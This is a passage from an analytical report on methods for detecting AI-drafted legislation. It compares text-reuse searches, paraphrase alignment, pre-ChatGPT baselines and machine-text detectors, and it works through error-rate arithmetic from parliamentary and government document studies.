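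Finally, language models are trained on existing statutes and can repeat them. If a chatbot's draft privacy bill includes a sentence from a 2018 law, it will also match any bill whose sponsor copied that sentence by hand. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that in ordinary use, about 7% to 15% of the text in a model's answers, depending on the model, belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appear word for word online. The median share was zero for stories and explanations written by people.

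Memorisation accounts for much of this overlap, though some could be common phrasing. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events in their training data as for later events. Aerni and colleagues did not test legal drafting, where the overlap is probably higher because statutes share so much standard wording.

### Sampling a reference library

An investigator who can't get the office's draft could build a reference library by asking each drafting tool for bills on many subjects, repeating each request, and storing the drafts with the tool's version and the date. The investigator would then search real bills for matches to the library, as the Legislative Influence Detector did with 2,400 model bills.

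Repeating each request makes the library more likely to include a tool's less common clauses. If a clause appears in 5% of a tool's drafts on a subject, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts includes it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for 10 drafts and 92% for 50. With five tools, 200 subjects and 50 repeats, the library would hold 50,000 drafts, about 20 times as many documents as the Detector's.

A bigger library also produces more accidental matches. If a human-written bill has a 0.1% chance of accidentally matching any one draft on its subject, it has about a 22% chance of matching at least one of the 250 drafts on that subject, assuming the drafts are independent. The real figure would be lower because the drafts resemble one another, but the investigator would have to measure it.

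The investigator must also guess what the office asked for. A one-sentence request like Rosário's is fairly easy to imitate, but an exchange in which the office pasted in another state's law and then asked for five rounds of revisions is not. Because vendors withdraw old models, a library for the 2027 legislative sessions should ideally be built from drafts collected during those sessions.

### Recognising a paraphrase

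A sampled library will rarely contain the exact sentence that reached a bill, so the search has to tolerate different wording. In *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, Furnas modifies the standard alignment algorithm to penalise substitutions between words with similar meanings less than ordinary mismatches or gaps. The modified algorithm represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears, and measures how similar two words are by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

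| Words compared | Score | Score if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2W | 20 |
| Different, with c of at least 0.5 | 2W × (c − 0.5) | 0 to 10 |
| Different, with c below 0.5 | −W | −10 |
| Different, and at least one is a very common word such as "of" | −W | −10 |

Suppose a draft contains "companies shall remedy violations within 60 days" and the bill contains "companies may cure violations within 60 days". The five identical words score 100. Standard alignment with the same values deducts 20 for the two substitutions, "shall" to "may" and "remedy" to "cure", leaving 80. If *c* is 0.7 for each pair, the semantic version instead adds 4 points per pair, giving 108.

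The algorithm is right to give points for matching "remedy" with "cure", but it also gives points for matching "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into an option. The two words occur in similar contexts, so their vectors may well be close. Furnas acknowledges that exact matching may suit legislation better for this reason. One could find the direction in the vectors that separates compulsory words from optional ones and give it a large weight, but Furnas does not test this. It would be simpler to list words such as "shall", "may", "not" and "unless", and have a person read every match in which one of them changes.

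Furnas tried the method on tweets by members of Congress and their challengers. It gave a higher score to pairs such as "serving our nation" and "serve our country", but Furnas had no hand-labelled pairs to show how often it was right. The method still compares words in order, so a lawyer who moves an exception to the start of a sentence can break the alignment.

Embeddings avoid that problem by representing a whole sentence or paragraph as one vector. In the 2025 plagiarism test, the best embedding method found 82% of the copied text, compared with 8% for word matching, but 42% of the text the embedding method flagged was not copied. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses both approaches to look for copying between states' guidance documents. It counts shared strings of 5, 8 and 10 words, and separately counts sentences with a similarity of at least 0.80, 0.90 or 0.98.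 This design would be sensible for bills too, because when two sentences have high similarity but no shared strings, one may be a paraphrase of the other.

A similarity of 0.80 is not strong evidence if both texts respond to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded 0.80. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity between models seems real. But two data broker bills with opposite rules on enforcement could easily score above 0.80. An investigator should therefore compare the sampled drafts with human-written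 bills on the same subject, not with bills in general.

### Matching in stages

Spangher and colleagues needed to recognise paraphrases on a much larger scale, to link millions of claims in public comments to the provisions of federal rules. An embedding search first found up to 500 candidate claims at a time. A classifier then processed the two texts in each pair together, which is slower but more accurate than comparing separate vectors. GPT-5-mini made the final decision on pairs that scored above 0.20.

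On pairs held back from training, the classifier raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini labelled about 48,000 pairs for this work, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. Some outside evidence suggests that the labels are good. People who checked samples from 11 steps of the project agreed with 95% of the labels, and the full system recovered 88% of the links that another researcher found in a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation.

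The method's F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, but below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six had only 1 to 25 true matches in the test data, so their scores are unreliable. The low scores are still a reason for caution in applying the method to bills, since a legislature may consider only a few bills on a subject, leaving very few examples for training or testing.

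DOCKET also suggests that a search for wording would miss about half of the apparent influence of comments on final rules. Where comments matched provisions that agencies had added to a final rule, GPT-5-mini judged that 26% had supplied wording and another 32% had supplied substance that the agency put in its own words. For modified provisions, the figures were 11% and 12%. Some agencies may have reached the same position without the comment, and human reviewers upheld only 80% of the judgements that wording had been taken.

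Spangher and colleagues used the same kind of matching to compare 6,954 proposed rules with their final versions, and found that 57% of the proposed provisions survived. A researcher with access to an AI tool's draft of a bill could use this matching to help measure what share of the draft's provisions survived in the final version.

Fewer studies examine bills themselves. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) trained classifiers on 4,721 pairs of legislative passages that people had sorted into five classes of similarity. For future research, *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) suggests letting an AI agent search a database of bill embeddings for signs that a policy has spread.

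### Testing for dependence instead of resemblance

Two bills can resemble each other without either depending on the other. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, try to separate the two by asking whether a possible source makes a text easier to predict. A language model calculates the probability of each word in the text twice, with and without the source in front of it. The gain for a word is:

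g = ln [ p(word | source, earlier words) / p(word | earlier words) ]

Suppose the model gives "60" a 10% chance of coming next without the source and an 80% chance with it. The gain is ln(0.80 / 0.10), or about 2.1. The model might already give the last word of "is amended by" a 95% chance without the source, so no source could add more than about 0.05. The method should therefore discount boilerplate without a separate correction.

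On pairs of scientific papers, Guo and colleagues detected reuse with an F1 of 0.94. On pairs of news articles about the same event, their classifier reported reuse in only 0.125% of cases, though it probably benefited from training on other such pairs. They did not test legislation, where the method could miss copying from a well-known statute because the scoring model may have already memorised it. Showing the model the statute would then add little information, and the bill could get a low score.

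An office may also ask a chatbot to combine several existing laws. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. Models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and competitors had to find the originals among 100,000. The best system searched with one sentence at a time, using both keywords and embeddings, and placed 85% of the originals among its top ten results. Keywords alone achieved 58% and embeddings alone 45%, a gap partly explained by the fact that rewriting tends to leave specialised terms unchanged. Keywords might help less with bills, since every bill on data brokers will use the term "data broker".

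These conditions were fairly favourable, since the organisers had selected the 200 merged papers partly because they retained recoverable traces of their sources. In a second set without this selection, they could not guarantee that every source was still traceable. They also tried matching papers only by their numbers, which models rarely change when paraphrasing, but this placed just 17% of the originals in the top ten. Matching by numbers would probably do even worse on bills, because so many of their deadlines are 30, 60 or 90 days.

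### Comparing clauses and choices

LobbyBack reconstructs a hidden model bill from similar state bills. An investigator could also apply its method to drafts sampled from an AI tool to recover the tool's typical clause. LobbyBack's reconstructions improved with more copies, and an investigator can generate as many drafts as the budget allows.

Unlike a model bill, a drafting tool's typical clause has no original text. It may be an average of many outputs, in wording that no office ever received. Keeping only the majority wording would also discard useful information. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers involved a river, but there were 36 other comparisons. A tool whose drafts usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation may sometimes give them 30 days or none, and the library should record how often each version appears.

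The best evidence that a tool helped draft a bill is a clause that is much more common in the tool's drafts than in existing statutes, which may not be the tool's most typical clause. A clause that appears in 80% of the tool's drafts and 70% of statutes provides almost no evidence, while one that appears in 40% of drafts and 1% of statutes is much more informative.

An investigator could get around rewording by comparing drafting choices, using the kind of coding sheet an audit would need. A 60-day period would be coded the same way however a lawyer phrased it, and changing "shall" to "may" would be coded as a different choice. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) takes a related approach to AI policy documents, comparing them on 31 policy attributes by using embeddings to measure how closely each document matches a written description of the attribute. Such attributes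 may be too broad to distinguish a 60-day period from a 30-day one.

Matching a bill's choices to a tool's defaults can mislead, because people often make the same choices. Suppose a tool has defaults on seven provisions, and half of human-written bills agree with it on each one. If the choices were independent, a human-written bill would match all seven about 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷), so about four of 500 such bills would match by coincidence. But the choices are not independent. If five states copied one privacy law that happened to match the tool's defaults, all five would appear machine-drafted. A long passage of matching, distinctive wording is much less likely to be a coincidence.

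### Subtracting the matches from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so bills introduced before that month should contain almost no chatbot text. If these bills match a library of drafts sampled from a model, the cause is probably chance, boilerplate or a shared source, such as an old law that influenced both the model and the bill's human drafter. Searching these older bills gives an estimate of how many recent bills would have matched even without AI drafting.

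In this invented example, an investigator searches two sets of privacy bills with the same library and the same cut-off.

| Bills introduced | Number searched | Matches | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| January 2019 to October 2022 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

Without the older bills, the investigator might report that 180 bills from 2025 show signs of machine drafting. Subtracting the earlier rate leaves 3 percentage points, or about 30 bills, which removes five sixths of the apparent signal. The standard error of the difference is:

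√(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so even the remaining 30 could be due to chance. The subtraction also can't show which bills make up the excess.

The number of machine-drafted bills could be higher than 30, because review may have removed the matching text from some of them. If 60% of machine-drafted bills still matched the library after review, and 15% of other bills matched by accident, the share of machine-drafted bills would be (0.18 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), or about 6.7%, which is 67 bills. This estimate has the same statistical uncertainty as the difference between 18% and 15%, and it also depends on the 60% figure, which nobody has measured.

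The background rate measured on older bills can be too high or too low. The model may have been trained on those bills, so its drafts could match them more closely than they match equally ordinary new bills. That would make the rate too high and hide real machine drafting. For new subjects, the rate may be too low. Few legislatures had considered generative AI before 2022, for example, so the model's sampled drafts on that subject had few older bills to match.

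Human copying can also change over the same period. *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* found extensive borrowing from interest groups and other states in laws on gender-affirming care and conversion therapy. To check for this, the investigator could repeat the search with a library of human-written laws from before November 2022. If matches to that library rose by 2 points, the investigator could attribute only 1 point of the 3-point rise in the example to AI.

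Legislators can also reintroduce old bills under new dates. According to *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* likewise identifies bills reintroduced in later sessions as a distinct source of similarity. The investigator should group a bill written in 2021 and reintroduced in 2025 with the older bills, counting each text once under its earliest date.

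### When the tool supplies someone else's text

A chatbot can influence a bill without writing any of it. Chatbots helped lead Vermont legislator Monique Priestley to the California law behind her bill on data held by the state. A text-reuse search would correctly trace the bill's wording to California, but it would not show that chatbots and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group she consulted, helped her choose that law.

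Priestley might have found California's law without AI. To test whether chatbots favour that law, an investigator could ask them many times which states protect such data well. If nearly every answer named California, chatbots could be spreading one state's policy to legislators across the country. But scholars already expect other states to follow California on AI, so a rise in copying from California since 2022 would not show that chatbots were responsible.

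McQue reports that Priestley also uploads draft bills to a language model and asks it to suggest revisions. If any of the model's suggestions reached this bill, they would be in the places where Vermont's text differs from California's, which a reuse search treats as noise. The differences could equally come from Priestley, legislative counsel or the digital rights group.

The reverse problem arises if a chatbot repeats an interest group's model bill without naming the group. Chatbots could plausibly have memorised model bills, because groups publish them online and states have copied some repeatedly. Aerni and colleagues found that long verbatim passages are rare in ordinary use. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a string of 100 characters that matched text online, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In the worst cases, though, nearly the whole answer already existed online, often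 in pieces from several sources.

If a drafting assistant repeated an interest group's model bill, a text-reuse search would easily find the match, but an investigator might wrongly accuse the sponsor of taking the text from a lobbyist. The sponsor could honestly deny having seen the group's bill. The group would still have shaped the wording, without contacting the sponsor.

An investigator could test the sponsor's explanation by asking the tool for a similar bill 50 times without mentioning the group. If distinctive passages from the model bill appeared in several drafts, the explanation would become more plausible. If they appeared in none, the tool probably produces them less than about 6% of the time for that request, though it might still have produced them for the office's actual request.

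### Where ordinary text reuse still works

Text-reuse methods still work well when a model bill is available and legislators have edited it only lightly, whether by hand or with AI. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, compared three model bills with 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. It split the texts into sentences and scored the similarity of each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model, each at least ten words long, scored 80% or more.

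| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | To mid-April 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, closely matched any of the three model bills. This is a low estimate of copying in general, since other model bills may exist. Pham and colleagues also shortened 245 long bills to the parts around their AI-related keywords, keeping an average of 23% of the words, so the search could have missed matches elsewhere in those bills.

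The comparison showed which bills were similar and which parts legislators had used. The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, followed the Lawyers' Committee's model almost section by section but left out the part on data security. An analyst could see this at once from a chart of matching sentences.

The results also largely agreed with earlier reporting by The Record, which had linked six state bills to Workday's model. Pham and colleagues' method missed one of the six, from Connecticut, because it fell below the threshold, but found a seventh in Oklahoma.

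Researchers still need to check dates. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four of the similar bills are from that year. Unless all four appeared in the last few weeks of the year, at least one predates the published model. Any earlier bill may have used a draft of the model, or the two may share an older source.

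## Telling machine-written from human-written legislative text

A detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, based on wording that is more common in models' output than in people's writing. Unlike a text-reuse search, it doesn't need a source to compare a bill with. Researchers have used detectors to find signs of growing AI use in parliamentary motions, ministers' statements and some government publications. Apparently nobody has published a detector's error rates on statutes, and there are good reasons to expect them to be higher than on other kinds of text.

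An investigator may want to determine whether one bill contains machine-written text, or to estimate what share of a legislature's bills do. Judging one bill is harder because a mistake can lead to a false accusation against its sponsor. When estimating a share, the investigator can subtract the expected number of mistakes without knowing which bills they affect.

The definition of "machine-written" also matters. A chatbot may have written a whole bill, suggested one clause or corrected the grammar. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that researchers usually test for text that models produce in response to the most common and direct prompts, which is only part of what people use them for. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram, a leading commercial detector, had high false positive rates under some definitions of AI text. It recommends building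 and testing each detector for one specific use.

### Judging one document

A detector gives a text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so an investigator who raises it to avoid false positives will miss more machine-written bills.

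Some detectors measure how easily a language model could have predicted each word. Models tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text looks machine-written. Other detectors, including Pangram, are classifiers trained on human-written and machine-written examples to learn which features separate them.

Commercial detectors do very well on everyday writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them and an older open-source detector, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across six genres and, for missed machine-written passages, across the four models.

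| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

These rates slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. But when they used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed only 1.3% to 2.7% of machine passages, while OriginalityAI missed 3% to 37%.

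The genres were news, blogs, novels, CVs, product reviews and restaurant reviews, so the results may not apply to law. The machine passages were also written entirely by AI, which is probably unusual for a bill. Two University of Chicago centres and a Google Cloud research programme funded the work, and the authors declare no conflicts of interest.

A threshold that suits one detector can be useless for another. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from an earlier benchmark that tested open-source detectors at a threshold of 0.5. One flagged none of the human-written texts as machine-written, and another flagged 99% of them. Running a free detector on a bill at the default setting therefore gives an investigator very little evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

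### Estimating the share in a collection

Running a detector on every document and counting the flags can give a badly wrong estimate of how much of a collection is machine-written. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that three older detectors gave almost the same estimate for a set of peer reviews regardless of how much machine text the set contained.

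Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, avoid classifying individual documents. They treat the collection as a mixture of two kinds of text:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P describes how often words occur in human writing, Q how often they occur in machine writing, and α is the machine-written share. The researchers estimated P from peer reviews written before ChatGPT. For Q, they gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive and had it review the same kind of papers. For each adjective t, they then calculated the share of human sentences, p(t), and the share of machine sentences, q(t), that contain it.

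The probability of a sentence x under the human distribution is the product of p(t) for every adjective it contains and 1 − p(t) for every adjective it lacks. The same calculation with q(t) gives its probability under the machine distribution. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most likely, which means maximising:

L(α) = Σ ln [ (1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ) ]

The calculation is simple with only one word. If "comprehensive" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 1.4% of the sentences in a new collection, the estimated machine share of that collection is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 10%. The full method combines the evidence from many adjectives, such as "meticulous", which became almost 35 times as common in reviews for one AI conference in 2024.

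Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences, and found no significant rise in such text in reviews for the Nature journals. Their method estimates the total without identifying which reviews were machine-written.

Some of the same researchers later studied text closer to government work. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the machine-written share of United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. To check the method, the researchers mixed human and machine releases in known proportions. The method returned 2.5% when the true share was zero and 13.1% when it was 10%. If it also overestimated the 2024 share by 3.1 percentage points, the true share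 was about 10.6%.

The method also errs in the opposite direction, because it can't reliably detect machine text that people have heavily edited. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound. Nobody knows how large this error is, but it would probably be larger for bills, which lawyers rewrite more thoroughly than press officers rewrite press releases.

The estimate also depends on using the right kind of human writing for comparison. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to summaries of scientific papers published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Using one benchmark for all fields and countries, they estimated the machine share at below 1% in mathematics but 17% in economics and management. The true share was presumably close to zero in both, but economists were already using more of the words that models favour.

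When Wu and Yao built a separate benchmark for each combination of country and field, the average stayed at 4% to 5%, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. A single benchmark for all 50 states could easily exaggerate the differences between legislatures in the same way. A state might appear to use more AI just because its drafting manual prefers certain words.

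### Parliamentary texts in Britain and Sweden

In the most relevant study of legislatures, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (June 2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained one detector for the UK Parliament and another for Sweden's. They knew of only one other study on detecting machine-written parliamentary text, which covered speeches.

The sample for each language included 1,400 human-written texts, 200 from each of seven periods between 2014 and 2020 (mid-2021 for Sweden). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote half of the machine texts in the British training set, while Gemini wrote all of the Swedish ones.

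The detectors classify a text by adding up weights for the words and two-word phrases in it:

s = b + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is essentially how often word or phrase i occurs, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. If s is zero or more, the detector labels the text machine-written. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ count the phrase's occurrences in the machine and human training texts. A phrase that occurs 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human texts starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then lowers the weights of phrases in human texts the detector wrongly flagged and raises the weights of phrases in machine texts the detector missed.

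Anyone can inspect these weights, which is an advantage over a commercial detector if a legislator disputes the result. In the British texts, for example, "United Kingdom" counts towards machine writing and "UK" towards human writing. But no single phrase determines the result in a text of normal length.

Suvanto and colleagues tested the detectors on paragraphs kept out of training. The British detector was right 95% of the time, with a false positive rate of 6.2%, and the Swedish one was right 97.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. These false positive rates are too high for a search that flags a text if any one of its paragraphs looks machine-written. At a rate of 6.2%, a human-written text of ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The researchers therefore ignored paragraphs that had fewer than 30 words or scores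 close to zero (within 5 for British texts and 7 for Swedish ones).

The detectors scored 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish texts from autumn 2021 to April 2026. The table gives the share of texts flagged when scored as a whole and the share with at least one flagged paragraph.

| UK period | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish session | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
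|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026, to April | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26, to April | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The first row for each country predates ChatGPT, so its flags, including one whole text per country, are almost certainly false positives. The later rise is much too large for errors at that rate to explain, especially in Sweden. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model", and read those that contained any of them. None disclosed any use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines are not binding.

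The Swedish texts were motions, in which members propose that parliament do something, and the British ones were written statements, so none of them were bills. Written statements normally come from ministers, and civil servants are probably their main drafters. The British texts are therefore evidence about government departments more than about ordinary MPs, although Chalmers University of Technology's headline, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, suggests otherwise.

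The British figure for whole texts in 2026 also rests on very few cases. In 2021, one flagged statement made up 0.13% of the total, so there were about 770 statements that year. At a similar pace, the 2.12% for early 2026 would be fewer than ten statements. The Swedish figures are more reliable. Chalmers University of Technology reports that about 300 of some 3,000 motions in the latest session had AI-assisted content, though about 30 of these could be false positives if the 2021–22 error rate still applied. It also reports no significant differences between political parties.

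Some of the apparent growth may come from the choice of training data. All the machine texts came from models available in 2026, so the detectors may be better at recognising recent AI writing than ChatGPT text from 2023. If so, AI use in the earlier years was higher than the table shows, and the increase since then was smaller. The paper acknowledges support from a Swedish AI research programme funded by the Wallenberg foundation, though its separate funding statement lists none.

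### How many flags are correct

An investigator can correct the flagged share for errors in the same way as the matches to a library of sampled drafts:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In 2026, 15.45% of British statements had at least one flagged paragraph, and the 2021 texts give a false positive rate of 2.35%. Suvanto and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for real statements that mix human and machine writing. If that rate is 80%, the true share is (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (0.80 − 0.0235), or about 16.9%.

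The next table shows what this means for 1,000 statements, and repeats the calculation for a legislature where only 1% of texts are machine-assisted.

| Per 1,000 texts | True share of 16.9% | True share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted texts | 169 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged, at 80% | 135 | 8 |
| Human-written texts | 831 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged, at 2.35% | 20 | 23 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 87% | 26% |

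The same detector's flags are right about seven times out of eight in the first legislature but only about one time in four in the second. When AI use is rare, human-written texts so outnumber AI-written ones that even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones. If the false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 2.35%, 89% of the flags in the second legislature would be correct. Pangram's false positive rate was about that low on everyday writing, but an investigator would have to show that it is as low on bills.

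The estimate for 2026 is sensitive to the assumed detection rate. A rate of 95% would give a true share of about 14%, and a rate of 50% would give about 27%. The estimate is less sensitive to the false positive rate. Nearly all of the 2022 statements also predate ChatGPT, so the 3.51% of them that were flagged should be mostly false positives too. Using that figure as the false positive rate instead of 2.35% lowers the 2026 estimate only from 16.9% to 15.6%, but it lowers the 2023 estimate from 2.7% to 1.2%. The British statements are therefore good evidence of AI use in 2026 but provide very little evidence of how soon after ChatGPT's release it began.

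### Government documents in the United States and China

Formal government documents show much less sign of AI than motions and statements do. Atkinson and O'Bryan (*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, 2026) collected 3,068 documents from 2021 and from 2024 to April 2026, drawn from ten American and Chinese government or official sources. The detector Pangram divided each document into passages and reported the share it judged machine-written. In 2021, the average share was close to zero for every source. By 2026, it was significantly above zero for the first four sources in this table, but not for the three most formal sources below them.

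| Source | Kind of text | Average share flagged, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* | Commentary in the Chinese army's newspaper | 14% | 9% to 21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules, news and commentary from the internet regulator | 13% | 7% to 19% |
| China's science ministry | Work briefings | 11% | 2% to 21% |
| *Military Review* | Essays in a US Army journal | 10% | 4% to 17% |
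| Federal Register | US rules and notices that mention AI | 1% | 0% to 3% |
| China's State Council | Formal policy instruments that mention AI | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Other Chinese ministries | Official documents that mention AI | 0% | 0% to 1% |

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, is the closest of the American sources to legislation. Its near-zero result could mean that agencies seldom use AI to write rules and notices, or that Pangram often misses machine-written legal prose. The 2021 baseline shows that Pangram rarely flags human-written notices, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because a detector that never flagged any legal text would also have scored zero in 2021.

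Some evidence supports each explanation. Pangram flagged about half of one 2026 notice, on the reorganisation of a health department office, as machine-written, so it can detect AI use in this kind of text at least sometimes. Official Chinese commentary on policy also scored only about 1% in 2026, even though it is ordinary explanatory prose, which suggests that some government offices use little AI. But both high-scoring examples that Atkinson and O'Bryan print from the internet regulator are essays about new rules, not the rules themselves, as one would expect if machine writing were easier to recognise in essays.

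The result might also miss the legally binding text. Atkinson and O'Bryan cut documents off after 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 from the Federal Register. Agencies usually explain a rule first and put the regulatory text at the end, so the cutoff probably removed the part most like a statute.

To help separate the two explanations, someone could ask several models to write rules and notices from realistic instructions, then see how many Pangram flags. If Pangram caught only 20% of machine-written legal passages, the 3% upper end of the Federal Register interval would be compatible with a true share of about 15%. If it caught 95%, agencies would almost certainly be using very little AI for finished text. Without such a test, the Federal Register result is only weak evidence that AI is absent from American rules.

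Grants from Pangram and from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, helped pay for the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose this and chose Pangram because of independent evaluations, including the one by Jabarian and Imas. Still, it would be good to repeat the study with a different detector.

### Why statutes are harder

Boilerplate such as "is amended by adding" is no evidence of who wrote it, because people and chatbots will both use it if the legislature's rules require it. The population method relies mainly on adjectives, which creates a related problem. A peer reviewer may call an experiment "commendable," but a drafter has no reason to use the word in a section on data brokers. Liang reports that the method was less accurate when it used adverbs, verbs or nouns instead.

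Predictable human prose can also look machine-written. In an experiment Liang describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. The flagged essays tended to have very predictable wording. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, detectors flagged more of them. Statutes also have a restricted vocabulary, though for different reasons.

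Detectors may be especially likely to flag famous human-written texts as machine-written, because models may have memorised them. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that commercial detectors have given a Chinese literary classic from 675 CE a machine-written score above 50%. A detector that measures predictability might also wrongly flag a much-copied state law. But the near-zero scores for the Federal Register in 2021 suggest that a good trained classifier can mostly avoid false alarms on formal prose. The bigger problem with such a classifier may be that it misses machine-written text.

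Detectors make more errors on short sections. The data broker clause from the earlier example has 34 words after legislative counsel rewrote it, barely above the minimum that Suvanto and colleagues used. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram's false positive rate on passages under 50 words reached 2.5% in one genre. GPTZero missed four of only nine short news passages written by one model.

An investigator could score a whole bill at once, but a bill may have text from a lobbyist, a chatbot, legislative counsel and a committee, and one machine-written page would hardly change the score of a long bill. Scoring each section separately could find that page. But in a human-written bill of 100 sections, even a false positive rate of 0.2% per section would give an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

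Redrafting is probably the biggest obstacle to detection. Suvanto and colleagues lowered a machine-written sentence's score from 13.6 to 8.8 by replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK". Replacing several more words with synonyms lowered it to 2.9, still on the machine side. But when they asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, it produced much shorter, restructured versions that scored about −0.3. Legislative counsel's changes are often closer to Gemini's than to a few synonym replacements, and counsel follow a manual that specifies choices such as "UK" or "United Kingdom". A detector applied to the text they produce may be measuring how closely it follows the manual.

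Editing can also make human writing look more machine-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones, with larger changes after heavier editing. For seven detectors, the changes were large enough to matter in practice. A detector could therefore flag a bill that a legislator wrote without AI because a lawyer edited it.

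Finally, models are trained on text that includes statutes, so they imitate the formal style that human drafters learn. This leaves fewer differences to detect than in an essay or a press release. The differences could shrink further if human drafters start to copy from machine-written laws. For example, a lawyer who reuses a section of a 2025 statute in 2027 might reproduce a chatbot's wording without having used a chatbot.

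### Calibrating a detector on legislation

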